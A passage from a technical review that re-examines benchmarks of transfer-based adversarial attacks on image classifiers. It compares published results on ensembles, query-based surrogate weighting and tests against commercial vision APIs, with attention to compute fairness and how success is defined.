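| NAA | 70.34% | 38.04% |
| FIA | 68.48% | 38.22% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |

RFA and DRA are the two strongest methods in the first column but the two weakest in the second. MoreBayesian, LGV and SGM still help, although by less against the 15 victims that Li and colleagues kept out of the tuning. Accuracy on those victims falls from 52.38% with the back-end alone to 50.79% with LGV, 49.87% with SGM and 47.13% with MoreBayesian. MoreBayesian and LGV used one sampled model per step, so their lead doesn't come from extra gradients during the attack, but both need fine-tuning beforehand.

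SGM's gains are the most consistent. It improves the combined back-end on all eight surrogates it can run on. This holds against the held-out victims and in two further tests, one at ε = 16/255 and one under the $L_2$ budget. At 16/255, the gain ranges from 2.7 points on ResNet-50 to 25.4 points on EfficientNetV2-M.

A useful method can also look ineffective when it is tested only on a weak back-end. SE and PNA, the two methods designed for transformers, do little on I-FGSM, where SE lowers accuracy by at most 2.0 points on any surrogate and PNA by at most 3.1. On the combined back-end with DeiT-B as the surrogate, PNA cuts accuracy from 36.58% to 19.76%, almost as much as SE does. But with ViT-B as the surrogate, both methods weaken the attack on the held-out victims, where accuracy rises from 42.13% to 44.36% with PNA and 49.70% with SE.

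TAP, which pushes apart the internal features of the clean and adversarial images, raises accuracy from 35.70% to 63.34% on ResNet-50. This evidence is weaker because TAP is one of the methods Li and colleagues did not tune.

### Generators against the combined back-end

Li and colleagues also compared published generators with the combined back-end, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. GAPF was the best generator, lowering average victim accuracy to 52.91%, while the averages for BIA, CDA, TTP and C-GSP ranged from 68.24% to 80.21%. The combined back-end lowered it to 31.14% without training a generator.

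GAPF works well against some models but poorly against others. It lowers VGG-19's accuracy to 6.20%, slightly below the back-end's 7.14%, but leaves ViT-B's at 85.76%, compared with 49.48% for the back-end. The test may also be too harsh on generators, because the group used published weights and a generator's success depends on the perturbation limit used in training. TTP and C-GSP were also designed for targeted attacks, and an untargeted test doesn't measure whether an attack produces a chosen label.

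GAPF, which Wang and colleagues list as LTP, is the best generator in their evaluation too, with an average success rate of 75.1% at ε = 16/255.

### Over 100 attacks under one setting

Wang and colleagues compared attacks within each category at ε = 16/255, mostly with ten steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM has an average success rate of 38.3% over their thirteen models and defences. The leading attacks have much higher averages: MEF among gradient-based attacks (77.5%), OPS among input augmentations (91.2%), BFA among new losses (71.6%) and DRA among attacks that change the surrogate (86.4%). These averages include results on the surrogate itself.

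Several later attacks don't beat MI-FGSM. AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts its step size as the Adam optimizer does. It averages 36.3% and is behind MI-FGSM on all twelve victims, though on some by only 0.1 points. Both attacks use one gradient per step, so a difference in compute doesn't explain the gap. I-FGS²M also averages less than MI-FGSM, but it has no momentum, so the comparison is less fair to it.

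IR and ILA slightly outperform MI-FGSM when their averages are recomputed from the individual results in their rows. The recomputed averages are 38.4% for IR and 39.4% for ILA, while the printed ones, 36.9% and 37.7%, put both below MI-FGSM. FIA's average should be 41.0%, not the printed 38.6%. TAIG stays below MI-FGSM either way, at 31.1% as printed and 34.5% recomputed.

Even after the correction, IR's success rate is within 1.5 points of MI-FGSM's on every victim, which suggests that its penalty on interactions did almost nothing at these settings. IR also failed to beat its matched baseline in TA-Bench. Yu and colleagues had found IR ahead of MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and transformers, so other settings may suit it better.

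Wang and colleagues point out that AI-FGTM and some other attacks score lower than the older VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers for this lack of improvement. In their table, ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM score below its 52.7%. But some of these ten compute far fewer gradients per step, so their lower scores may only reflect less compute.

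The same weakness affects the five highest-ranked gradient-based attacks (MEF, PGN, FGSRA, GRA and GAA), which all combine gradients from several points near the current image. MEF samples neighbouring points to find regions where the surrogate's loss stays high under small changes. This may well be the best idea of the five, but the table doesn't show how much of MEF's result comes from the idea and how much from the extra gradients.

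### What OPS costs

OPS has the highest untargeted average of any attack in the benchmark, and its cost can vary by a factor of hundreds. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, introduced it as a way of imitating many surrogates with one. At each step it draws $N_e$ random perturbations, applies $N_p$ random transformations to the image with each of them, and averages the gradients together with the gradient of the unmodified image. Over $T$ steps, this takes

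$$C = T\,(N_p N_e + 1)$$

gradient evaluations per image. Ten steps with $N_p = N_e = 1$ cost 20 evaluations, ten steps with both at 10 cost 1,010, and ten steps with both at 30, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues plot, cost 9,010. MI-FGSM costs 10.

Wang and colleagues give the two numbers only in their code, so their paper doesn't show how much computation the 91.2% took. Guo and colleagues plot success against running time for images made on ResNet-18 and tested on a vision transformer. The five success rates printed beside the OPS results are 71.2%, 74.6%, 75.3%, 75.0% and 76.3%. If these belong to the five largest settings, from 10 to 30, then using nine times as many gradients raised the success rate by only about five percentage points, and about 1,000 evaluations would give most of the benefit.

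Guo and colleagues conclude that OPS transfers better than its rivals and needs less compute. Their plot is better evidence than a single success rate, but it shows OPS at many settings and each rival at only one. A baseline that also averages made VT redundant, but it wouldn't do the same to OPS, because averaging over random copies is the main idea of OPS. It is still unclear whether OPS's transformations beat simpler ones, such as DI's resizing, at the same number of gradients. OPS also did best in a separate test, in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared seven attacks at ε = 4/255.

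### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Some attacks can be compared across the benchmarks under fairly similar conditions, because Li and colleagues also ran theirs at ε = 16/255. The table gives the victims' average error rates on adversarial images made on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues' figures cover nine victims and use I-FGSM as the back-end. Wang and colleagues' figures are recomputed over the seven undefended victims, excluding the surrogate.

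| Attack | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 23.0% | 19.6% |
| SGM | 50.5% | 47.2% |
| LinBP | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| DRA | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| ILA | 46.5% | 38.1% |
| FIA | 55.6% | 39.4% |
| NAA | 69.6% | 40.4% |

For each of the first four attacks, the published and re-evaluated results differ by less than four points, even though the victim models differ and Wang and colleagues add momentum to most attacks. Some of that agreement is probably luck. The other three attacks all work on a middle layer and do much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests. The error rate NAA causes is 29 points lower there, and NAA fools its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images.

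Two differences in settings could explain this. Li and colleagues used validation images to choose the middle layer for each surrogate, and they ran 100 steps instead of ten. A feature-level attack does not directly optimize for a change of label, so it may need more steps to cause one. This explanation is inferred from the settings. Running NAA in TransferAttack with the layer from TA-Bench, then with 100 steps, then with both would test it.

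Liang and Pun argue that attacks based on input transformations behave quite differently when run for many steps, so results from short runs can be misleading. They also argue that using the same parameters for every surrogate greatly weakens transfer.

#### More steps weaken the baseline

Extra steps hurt I-FGSM. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked Inception v3 with images made on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with 20. They trace part of the problem to the sign function. For a single pixel value with gradient $g_i$, the update is

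$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i,$$

which is ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of $\alpha/|g_i|$. As the gradient shrinks near a maximum, this step size grows, so the attack can overshoot or oscillate. Their remedy stops the step size for each pixel value from ever increasing. They prove that a momentum version converges, assuming that the loss is concave within the budget, but convergence on the surrogate doesn't guarantee transfer. In their own tests the change improved both transfer and stability.

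This matters for TA-Bench because Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM for 100 steps. If its transfer success peaked well before then, the gains in the I-FGSM column are larger than they would be over a well-tuned baseline. Part of NAA's 19-point gain, which disappeared with the stronger back-end, may therefore have come from the weak baseline.

#### DRA and the budget

DRA has the sharpest apparent contradiction, since it weakens the combined back-end in TA-Bench but leads its category in Wang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' results at two budgets explain most of it. The figures are victim accuracy, again with ResNet-50:

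| Method added | I-FGSM, 8/255 | Combined, 8/255 | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Combined, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% | 76.99% | 15.30% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 15.18% | 9.67% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 13.43% | 14.66% |

With a simple back-end, DRA helps greatly at both budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. Wang and colleagues used a simple back-end (MI-FGSM) and the larger budget, so their result agrees with TA-Bench's under similar conditions. With the combined back-end, DRA hurts at 8/255 and makes little difference at 16/255, where its 0.6-point advantage could be due to chance.

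Augmentation also makes DRA slightly worse at both budgets, so a fair test should let DRA run without it. At 16/255, DRA on plain I-FGSM (13.43%) beats the combined back-end alone (15.30%), but SGM (12.57%), LGV (10.93%) and RFA (9.67%) on the combined back-end are stronger. DRA would probably lose its lead in its category if every method could use its best back-end.

Li and colleagues describe their conclusions at 16/255 as consistent with those at 8/255, apart from DRA overtaking RFA on I-FGSM. They don't mention that RFA hurts the combined back-end by 7.3 points at 8/255 but helps it by 5.6 at 16/255. The gain from ILA++ also rises at the larger budget, from 0.9 points to 4.2. A likely reason for RFA's change is that its adversarially trained surrogate resists small perturbations, so the attack can make little progress at 8/255. Measuring the surrogate's own error rate at both budgets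 would test this explanation.

The choice of victims explains only part of DRA's lead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DRA is 12.0 points ahead of AWT, the next best attack on ResNet-50 in its category, and 7.3 points ahead when only the seven undefended victims are counted. DRA also does well against defences in TA-Bench. Adding it to the combined back-end reduces accuracy on three adversarially trained victims from 94.17% to 88.32% at 8/255, although it otherwise weakens that back-end.

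#### VT and the missing baseline

VMI-FGSM, which adds variance tuning (VT) to MI-FGSM, beat MI-FGSM by 14.4 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but VT failed in TA-Bench. The two results are compatible because only TA-Bench included a baseline that used the same number of gradients.

Admix beat DI 56.6% to 49.6% in their tests, possibly for a similar reason, but DI won when Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of copies.

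### Targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps and tested some untargeted attacks with a target label as well. In the table, the averages for victims and defences are recomputed from their results for input augmentations on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Designed for targets | Surrogate | Seven undefended victims | Five defences | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | no | 100.0% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 56.6% |
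| Everywhere | yes | 99.8% | 54.0% | 11.8% | 41.3% |
| OPS | no | 84.4% | 23.7% | 47.9% | 37.7% |
| DeCoWA | no | 100.0% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 23.8% |
| ODI | yes | 98.8% | 21.9% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
| SU | yes | 100.0% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 10.8% |

L2T has the highest average of any targeted attack in the benchmark, although it was not designed for targeted attacks. On every victim model, it matches or beats Everywhere, the best input augmentation designed for targeted attacks. Everywhere tiles the input with small regions of the image so that the surrogate's attention covers all of it. The best attack of any kind designed for targeted use is M3D, a generator, which averages 46.8%.

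In Wang and colleagues' table, the four specialized input augmentations average 20.7% and the five untargeted ones average 31.9%, although they write that the specialized ones generally perform better. The comparison may favour L2T on compute, however. According to *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which introduced L2T, the attack samples several sequences of transformations at each step and updates the probabilities of choosing them as it proceeds. With $L$ sequences per step, 300 steps require at least $300L$ gradient evaluations. To show that the learned choice of transformations explains L2T's lead, an evaluator would need to run Everywhere with as many gradient evaluations as L2T, and also run L2T with fixed probabilities.

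L2T is also strong against only some kinds of victim. Of the five defences, it scores 86.8% against HGD, a denoiser, but at most 2.9% against each of the others. OPS does far better on those four, although its unusually high targeted scores on defences still need a separate check.

Some of the low targeted scores probably reflect poor settings. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient for 300 steps should nearly always reach the target label on the surrogate, as L2T and SU do. The logit attack reaches it on only 57.2% of images and averages 14.8%. BFA, the best of the new losses in the untargeted test, reaches the target on 24.8% of images on its own surrogate and averages 4.3%. BFA's score is weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that targeted attacks need specialized losses, because an attack that usually fails on its own surrogate hasn't had a proper test of transfer.

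### Verdicts by protocol

Each verdict in the table applies to the protocol listed beside it. "Combined" means UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, which Li and colleagues ran with 100 steps. "Common setting" means the tests Wang and colleagues ran at ε = 16/255.

| Method | Verdict | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| SGM | Helps on all eight surrogates | Combined; held-out victims at 8/255, and a second test at 16/255 |
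| MoreBayesian, LGV | Help, but need fine-tuning | Combined, ResNet-50, 8/255 |
| PNA, SE | Help greatly on DeiT-B, but not on ViT-B against held-out victims | Combined, 8/255 |
| LinBP | Helps greatly on ConvNeXt-B, hurts greatly on EfficientNetV2-M | Combined, 8/255 |
| ILA++ | Gains 0.9 points at 8/255 and 4.2 at 16/255 | Combined, ten surrogates |
| NAA | Gain disappears | Combined, ten surrogates, 8/255 |
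| FIA | Hurts | Combined, ten surrogates, 8/255 |
| RFA | Hurts at 8/255, helps at 16/255 | Combined, ResNet-50 |
| DRA | Leads its category on a simple back-end; hurts at 8/255 on the combined one | Common setting; combined, ResNet-50 |
| SI, Admix | No gain on average when added to the other augmentations | Combined, ten surrogates, 8/255 |
| VT | Beats MI-FGSM with more compute, loses at equal compute | Common setting; matched baseline |
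| IR, TAIG | No clear gain over MI-FGSM, and lose at equal compute | Common setting; matched baselines |
| AI-FGTM | Loses to MI-FGSM at equal compute | Common setting |
| GAPF (LTP) | Best generator, but weaker than the combined back-end | Published weights, ResNet-152, 8/255 |
| MEF, OPS | Lead their categories; unproven at equal compute | Common setting, ten steps |
| L2T | Best targeted average; unproven at equal compute | Common setting, 300 steps |

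## Re-testing attacks that use several surrogates or a few queries

In an ensemble attack, each of the $K$ surrogates gets a weight $w_k$, normally $1/K$, in the average of the models' probabilities, logits or losses. If $p_k$ is surrogate $k$'s probability for the true label $y$ and $z_k$ is its vector of logits, the attacker maximizes one of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k.$$

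Equal weights don't always give the surrogates equal influence. The derivative of each formula with respect to surrogate $k$'s own logit for the true label has the size

$$\frac{w_k\, p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_j w_j p_j}, \qquad w_k(1-\bar p), \qquad w_k(1-p_k),$$

where $\bar p$ is the true label's probability under the averaged logits. Take two surrogates with equal weights, one that still gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and one that the image already fools, with a probability of 0.01. When the attacker averages losses, the fooled model's logit counts about ten times as much as the other's (0.99 against 0.10). When the attacker averages probabilities, the model that is still right counts about nine times as much (0.09 against 0.0099). With averaged logits, the two count equally. Two papers that both report an equal-weight baseline may therefore have run quite different attacks. Wang and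 colleagues credit their plain ensemble to Liu and colleagues, who averaged probabilities, but leave the details of each attack to their code.

### The ensemble table without its surrogates

Several newer methods replace the plain average. SVRE corrects the average gradient for the variance between models. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues, presents AdaEA, which adapts the models' weights and reduces conflicts between their gradients. SMER attacks the surrogates in small random batches and uses reinforcement learning to set their weights. CWA looks for a flat region of the loss where the surrogates' local optima lie close together. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls such a region a common weakness.

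Wang and colleagues compared these methods at ε = 16/255 with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. Their published averages cover thirteen models and defences, including the four surrogates. The table's other columns are recomputed without those four. The last row, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, comes from a separate test with the same images and budget.

| Method | Printed average | Nine held-out victims | Four transformers | Five defences |
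|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| Equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Ghost | 43.9% | 30.1% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| MI-FGSM, one surrogate | 38.3% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 31.5% |

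Wang and colleagues' results suggest that AdaEA, SVRE and SMER do about as well as weighting the surrogates equally. AdaEA is ahead by 0.4 points, almost entirely because of one defence, the denoiser HGD, and SVRE and SMER are less than a point behind. Differences this small could easily be chance on 1,000 images. The fourth method, CWA, also scores below equal weights. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that all four methods outperform them.

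CWA does much worse, but it may not have been tested properly. It is meant to find a perturbation that works on every surrogate, yet it fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on only 87.1% of images, while the plain average fools each of the four surrogates on at least 99.4%. The original paper reports better transfer in both classification and object detection, so it is worth checking the settings before dismissing the method.

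Adding surrogates raises success far more than reweighting them. With MI-FGSM's update rule, going from one surrogate to four raises success on the nine held-out victims from 27.7% to 52.2%, but takes 40 gradients per image instead of 10. Compute alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because VMI-FGSM normally takes about 200 gradient evaluations on ResNet-50 and averages only 43.4% on the same nine victims.

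One of the nine, the purifier NRP, may not be truly held out, because the classifier behind it may be one of the surrogates or closely related to one. The five methods that combine all four surrogates succeed against NRP on 90.7% to 96.0% of images, far above their rates on any other held-out victim. Leaving NRP out lowers the plain average to 47.0% but doesn't change the order of the methods.

### Which methods used all four models

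The table's caption lists four surrogates for every method, but Wang and colleagues describe Ghost, LGV and MBA (called MoreBayesian in TA-Bench) as building many variants of a single model. Ghost does this by applying dropout and perturbing skip connections.

Ghost's results fit the description better than the caption. It fools ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but VGG-16 on 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 on 70.6% and Inception v3 on 51.6%. An attack that used gradients from all four models should do much better on the last three. LGV's rates on the four models range from 80.6% to 97.2%, which also suggests a single surrogate. MBA's rates are all at least 96.5%, which fits both the description and the caption.

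If MBA did use only ResNet-50, its lead would suggest that one fine-tuned surrogate can beat four ordinary ones, though fine-tuning takes extra compute. It would not show how to weight an ensemble. Zheng and colleagues rank a method they call Bayesian Attack, apparently the same one, first among targeted transfer attacks in BlackboxBench, so MBA's lead is less likely to be a fluke. A fair comparison would give equal weights to four fine-tuned models, one per architecture, and run MBA on the same four with the same number of gradients.

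Another proposal is to use checkpoints from one model's training as surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Models Training* (2025) reports that well-chosen checkpoints consistently transfer better than ordinary ensembles, and attributes this to less overfitting. Its surrogates reached an average success rate of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 after training on only 5,000 images. Wang and colleagues blame Ghost's poor result on a lack of diversity among its variants, but MBA's success suggests that variants of one network can be diverse enough if the attacker changes the weights in the right way.

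### Adjusting the weights with queries

An attacker who can send the victim a few images can use its answers to choose the weights. BASES, which Cai (2022) introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, alternates between two steps. For a target label $t$, it first makes an image on the surrogates with the current weights,

$$x(w) = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}(f_k(x'), t),$$

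then sends the image to the victim $f$ and changes the weights to reduce the victim's loss,

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(f(x(w)), t).$$

The search starts from equal weights and then gives more weight to the surrogates that turn out to be useful. Cai reports over 90% targeted success with an average of three queries per image, at least 30 times fewer than the best earlier methods.

Those earlier methods were other query attacks, so the factor of 30 doesn't separate the benefit of the weight search from that of a good set of surrogates. BASES used 20 surrogates, according to the slides by Brau and colleagues, and their weights add up to 1, which leaves 19 free values. Three queries test only three points in that space, so much of the success probably came from the set of surrogates, with the search choosing among images that were already close to fooling the target model.

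### What TransferBench found

Brau and colleagues built TransferBench to separate these effects. They ran eight published attacks that combine surrogates with queries:

| Attack | Year | Surrogates in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| SubSpace | 2019 | 3 |
| SimbaODS | 2020 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 2020 | 3 |
| GFCS | 2022 | 4 |
| BASES | 2022 | 20 |
| GAA | 2024 | 4 |
| DSA | 2024 | 3 |
| DSWEA | 2025 | 10 |

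Not all of these attacks adjust weights. Hybrid, for example, starts an ordinary query attack from transferred images. Brau and colleagues compared all eight with a plain average and other query-free baselines in 17 settings, under the same query budget.

The poster reports that success depends mostly on the surrogate pool. Success rates were high with surrogates from the victim's own family and much lower with those from other families. The poster concludes that similarity between surrogate and victim, more than the design of the attack, explains most of the gains in earlier papers. It also reports that using queries to refine the weights never beat the plain average. An attacker did better by using each query only to check whether an image worked.

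Brau and colleagues state their findings more strongly in some places than in others. Their abstract says that refinement has "little to no benefit", while the poster says that it never helps. The slides put the published methods below the baselines in every scenario, but the poster claims this only for diverse or mismatched surrogates. None of the three gives success rates or the number of queries allowed, so they show the direction of the differences but not their size.

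### Does similarity explain the gains?

Other work has also found that ensembles are weaker when the victim comes from another family. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, which introduced SMER, Tang (2024) reports that existing methods transfer well from convolutional surrogates to convolutional victims, but that their success drops significantly on transformers and with mixed ensembles. Tang attributes this to the methods forcing the surrogates to agree, and SMER is meant to leave each model more freedom. In Wang and colleagues' transformer results, which are a small test of that idea, SMER beats equal weights by only 0.9 points, and most of the lead comes from one victim, Swin.

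Their table can't show how much similarity helps, because all four of its undefended convolutional networks are surrogates. A test of this would need at least one convolutional network that the attacker doesn't use.

The claim that similarity between surrogate and victim matters more than attack design is too broad if it covers all transfer attacks. OPS, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, averages 94.8% on the four transformers, against 54.4% for the plain average of four models. OPS may use many times more gradients, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a different attack can overcome a poor match between surrogate and victim. Brau and colleagues' finding is better applied only to the ensemble attacks they ran, which are new mainly in how they use queries.

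TransferBench calls attacks on robust models an open problem, and describes that scenario as robust victims with surrogates from the same family. But in Awad and colleagues' tests, robust victims were far easier to fool when the surrogates were adversarially trained too. If TransferBench's surrogates had standard training, part of the victims' resistance may come from that mismatch, and robust surrogates would be the first thing to try.

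### When queries could still help

A weight search can only find a useful surrogate if the pool contains one and the attacker doesn't already know which it is. If the pool consists of models related to the victim, most surrogates are useful, so equal weights work well. A pool from other model families may contain no good match. The search can help most with a large mixed pool that has one or two models related to the victim, because equal weights dilute their gradients. None of TransferBench's three types of scenario clearly uses such a pool, but BASES, with its 20 surrogates, may well have used one.

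Large surrogate pools are realistic, since anyone can download dozens of classifiers. Brau and colleagues treat them as a flaw in earlier tests, which is reasonable when one method gets 20 models and its rival gets four. Most of the computation in using a large pool comes from calculating a gradient on each model. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes to limit this by using a fixed number of surrogates per step and changing them between steps. With ten steps and four models per step, attacking an image still takes 40 gradient evaluations but can use up to 40 models. The method selects diverse models at each step, so its natural baseline is a random choice of four from the same pool.

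Queries may also be more useful for choosing a surrogate once than for tuning weights on every image. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) found that a transfer attack from a randomly chosen source model can do far worse than a black-box attack. Its method, FiT, uses a few preliminary queries to choose the source, and the paper reports that this is highly effective for both single models and ensembles. An attacker who uses 20 queries to choose a source and then attacks 1,000 images averages 0.02 queries per image. This result is compatible with TransferBench, because choosing a model that transfers is a different task from refining the weights for one image.

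### Separating the pool, the tries and the feedback

To find out what the queries contribute, an evaluator can give several attackers the same surrogates, the same number of queries and the same number of gradients per image:

- **Equal weights, one try.** This measures what the pool achieves alone.
- **Equal weights, repeated tries.** The attacker makes a new image for each query and stops when one works. The attack needs a random start or random augmentation, since a deterministic attack would produce the same image every time.
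- **Random weights, repeated tries.** The attacker draws new weights for each query and ignores the victim's answers, except to stop after a success.
- **Weights chosen from feedback.** This is the published method.

Suppose these four fool the victim on 600, 820, 870 and 880 of 1,000 images. A paper that compared only the first and the last would attribute all 280 extra successes to refinement, although 270 of them need at most yes-or-no feedback.

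Both attackers should get the same number of gradient evaluations, because each new set of weights requires a new attack on the surrogates. With 20 surrogates and ten steps, an attacker who makes three queries uses 600 gradient evaluations, while one who submits a single equal-weight image uses 200. The evaluator should let the single-try attacker use another 400, for instance on augmented copies of the image.

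The average number of queries per success, which TransferBench reports beside the success rate, can mislead on its own. If attack A fools the victim on 500 images with one query each, its average is 1. If attack B fools the same 500 with one query each and another 300 with ten each, its average is 4.4, even though it fools every image A does just as quickly. Plotting the share of images fooled after one query, two queries and so on avoids this problem, and the first point shows the attack's success rate before it gets any feedback from the victim.

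The victim model must also return the same type of output as the deployed system it represents. A search that lowers the victim's loss needs class probabilities, while checking whether an attack succeeded requires only the predicted label. If the deployed system returns only labels, the evaluator should restrict the refinement method to labels or drop it from the comparison.

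## Testing commercial vision services and deployed models

A researcher who sends adversarial images to a commercial vision service doesn't know what data the provider trained the model on, or how the service resizes and compresses an upload. The provider can also replace the model without telling anyone. Deciding whether an attack has worked takes some thought too, because services have their own labels and usually return several for each image. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* gives the example of an unaltered photograph of a baseball, which Amazon's Rekognition labelled "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that accepted only "Baseball" as the top label would count this result as an error.

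Services also charge for requests and limit how many a customer can send, so samples tend to be small. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images per attack on their local models, but their budget limited them to 100 on Google Cloud Vision. At a success rate near 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points with 5,000 images and 9.3 with 100.

### Three definitions of success

Suppose a service labels a clean photograph Fox (0.93), Wildlife (0.90) and Snow (0.84). An attacker alters the photograph to get the label "teapot", and the service now returns Wildlife (0.88), Fox (0.71), Snow (0.66) and Teapot (0.52). The evaluator could count the attack as a success if the top label has changed, if the original top label is missing, or if the target label is present. The last two definitions need a confidence cut-off, below which the evaluator ignores a label.

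| Cut-off | Top label changed | Original label gone | Target concept present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.60 | yes | no | no |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | no |

The verdict also depends on which labels the evaluator accepts as correct. If "Wildlife" is an acceptable label for a fox, the original concept is still present at all three cut-offs, and the change in the top label is harmless.

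The right definition of a successful attack depends on how the service's customer uses the labels. A filter that blocks pictures with a forbidden label fails when that label disappears, whatever replaces it. A search engine that indexes pictures by all their labels can return a false result if the target concept appears among them, even if the correct labels remain. A change in the top label matters only to a customer who uses only that label.

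*Transfer Attacks Revisited* formalizes the second and third definitions. Write the response $P$ as a set of pairs $(l, s)$, each a label and its confidence score. For every ImageNet class $c$, the evaluator makes a list $M_c$ of the service's labels that count as that class. Then $c$ matches the response if

$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\ \ l\in M_c \ \text{ and } \ s>\sigma,$$

where σ is the cut-off. The paper calls an image misclassified if its original class doesn't match the response, and matched if the wrong class that the surrogate predicted does. An image can be both, either or neither.

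The researchers set σ at 50% for Google and Amazon but at 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give low scores to many labels. They aimed to remove as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy on clean images. They built each list $M_c$ by picking the relevant labels from a service's responses to clean images of the class. A list that is too short makes the misclassification rate too high and the matching rate too low, and a list that is too broad has the opposite effect. A correct synonym that the service gives only for the altered image also counts as an error. A reviewer who doesn't know which attack produced the unlisted labels could check them for such cases.

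### Clarifai, 2016

Liu and colleagues relied on their own judgement instead of lists when they tested Clarifai. They first submitted their 100 original photographs and judged the returned labels to be correct. Then they submitted 400 adversarial images, consisting of an untargeted and a targeted version of each photograph made on VGG-16 and the same two versions made on an ensemble of four networks. Most of the untargeted images fooled the service, though the paper doesn't give an exact rate. It does give rates for the targeted ones:

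| Targeted images made on | RMS change, in grey levels | Labels irrelevant to the photograph | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

The ensemble's images also had larger perturbations, which may explain part of its lead. But perturbation size probably doesn't explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because larger perturbations made on a single network didn't help target labels transfer in the group's local tests. A ResNet-152 that the attack hadn't used gave the same ensemble images the exact target label 38% of the time. The targeted attack succeeded less often on Clarifai than on this local model, even though the Clarifai test used a more lenient definition of success.

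It isn't clear how lenient that definition was. One printed example is a photograph of a dogsled with the target "rose hip", for which Clarifai returned cherry, branch, fruit, food and season. People would disagree about whether those labels are close to the target. The printed examples also list labels by rarity, rarest first, rather than by confidence, so readers can't tell how prominent the target concept was. A repeat of the test should have at least two people rate the labels without knowing how each image was made, and report how often the raters agree.

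### Four cloud platforms, 2022

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reports a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The researchers combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to get 180 settings, and applied each setting to the same 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes. This produced 36,000 adversarial images and, across the four services, 144,000 requests. The perturbation budget was about 25 grey levels. The researchers call this a stress test because some of the noise is visible.

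The first two columns of rates are averages over all attacks with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Original class gone | Surrogate's wrong class present | Original class gone, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

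Alibaba does best on one definition and almost worst on the other. Its second rate is higher than its first, so it must have returned both the original class and the wrong one for at least 3.3% of the images. The choice of definition can also change which surrogate looks better, since pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet lowered the first rate by 1.8 points but raised the second by 2.0. The researchers conclude that "similarity" between surrogate and victim is hard to define. They also warn against ranking the companies on these figures, which depend on the ten classes and the hand-made lists.

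The noise results give the strongest reason to doubt that the first column measures transfer. To make these images, the researchers randomly shifted every colour value up or down by the full 25 levels, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate misclassified the image. The noise removed the original class more often than the average gradient attack did on all four services, with an average success rate of 29%. The paper's regressions imply that FGSM, which also uses nearly the whole budget, succeeded on average on about 21% of images with ResNet surrogates and 31% with VGG surrogates.

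The researchers take this as evidence that transfer depends on the $L_2$ size of the perturbation. It also suggests that much of the success at this budget came from damage to the image. The noise isn't a pure control, since the researchers selected it partly by using the surrogate, but fresh, unselected noise would be easy to test. The rates also include any errors the services made on the clean photographs.

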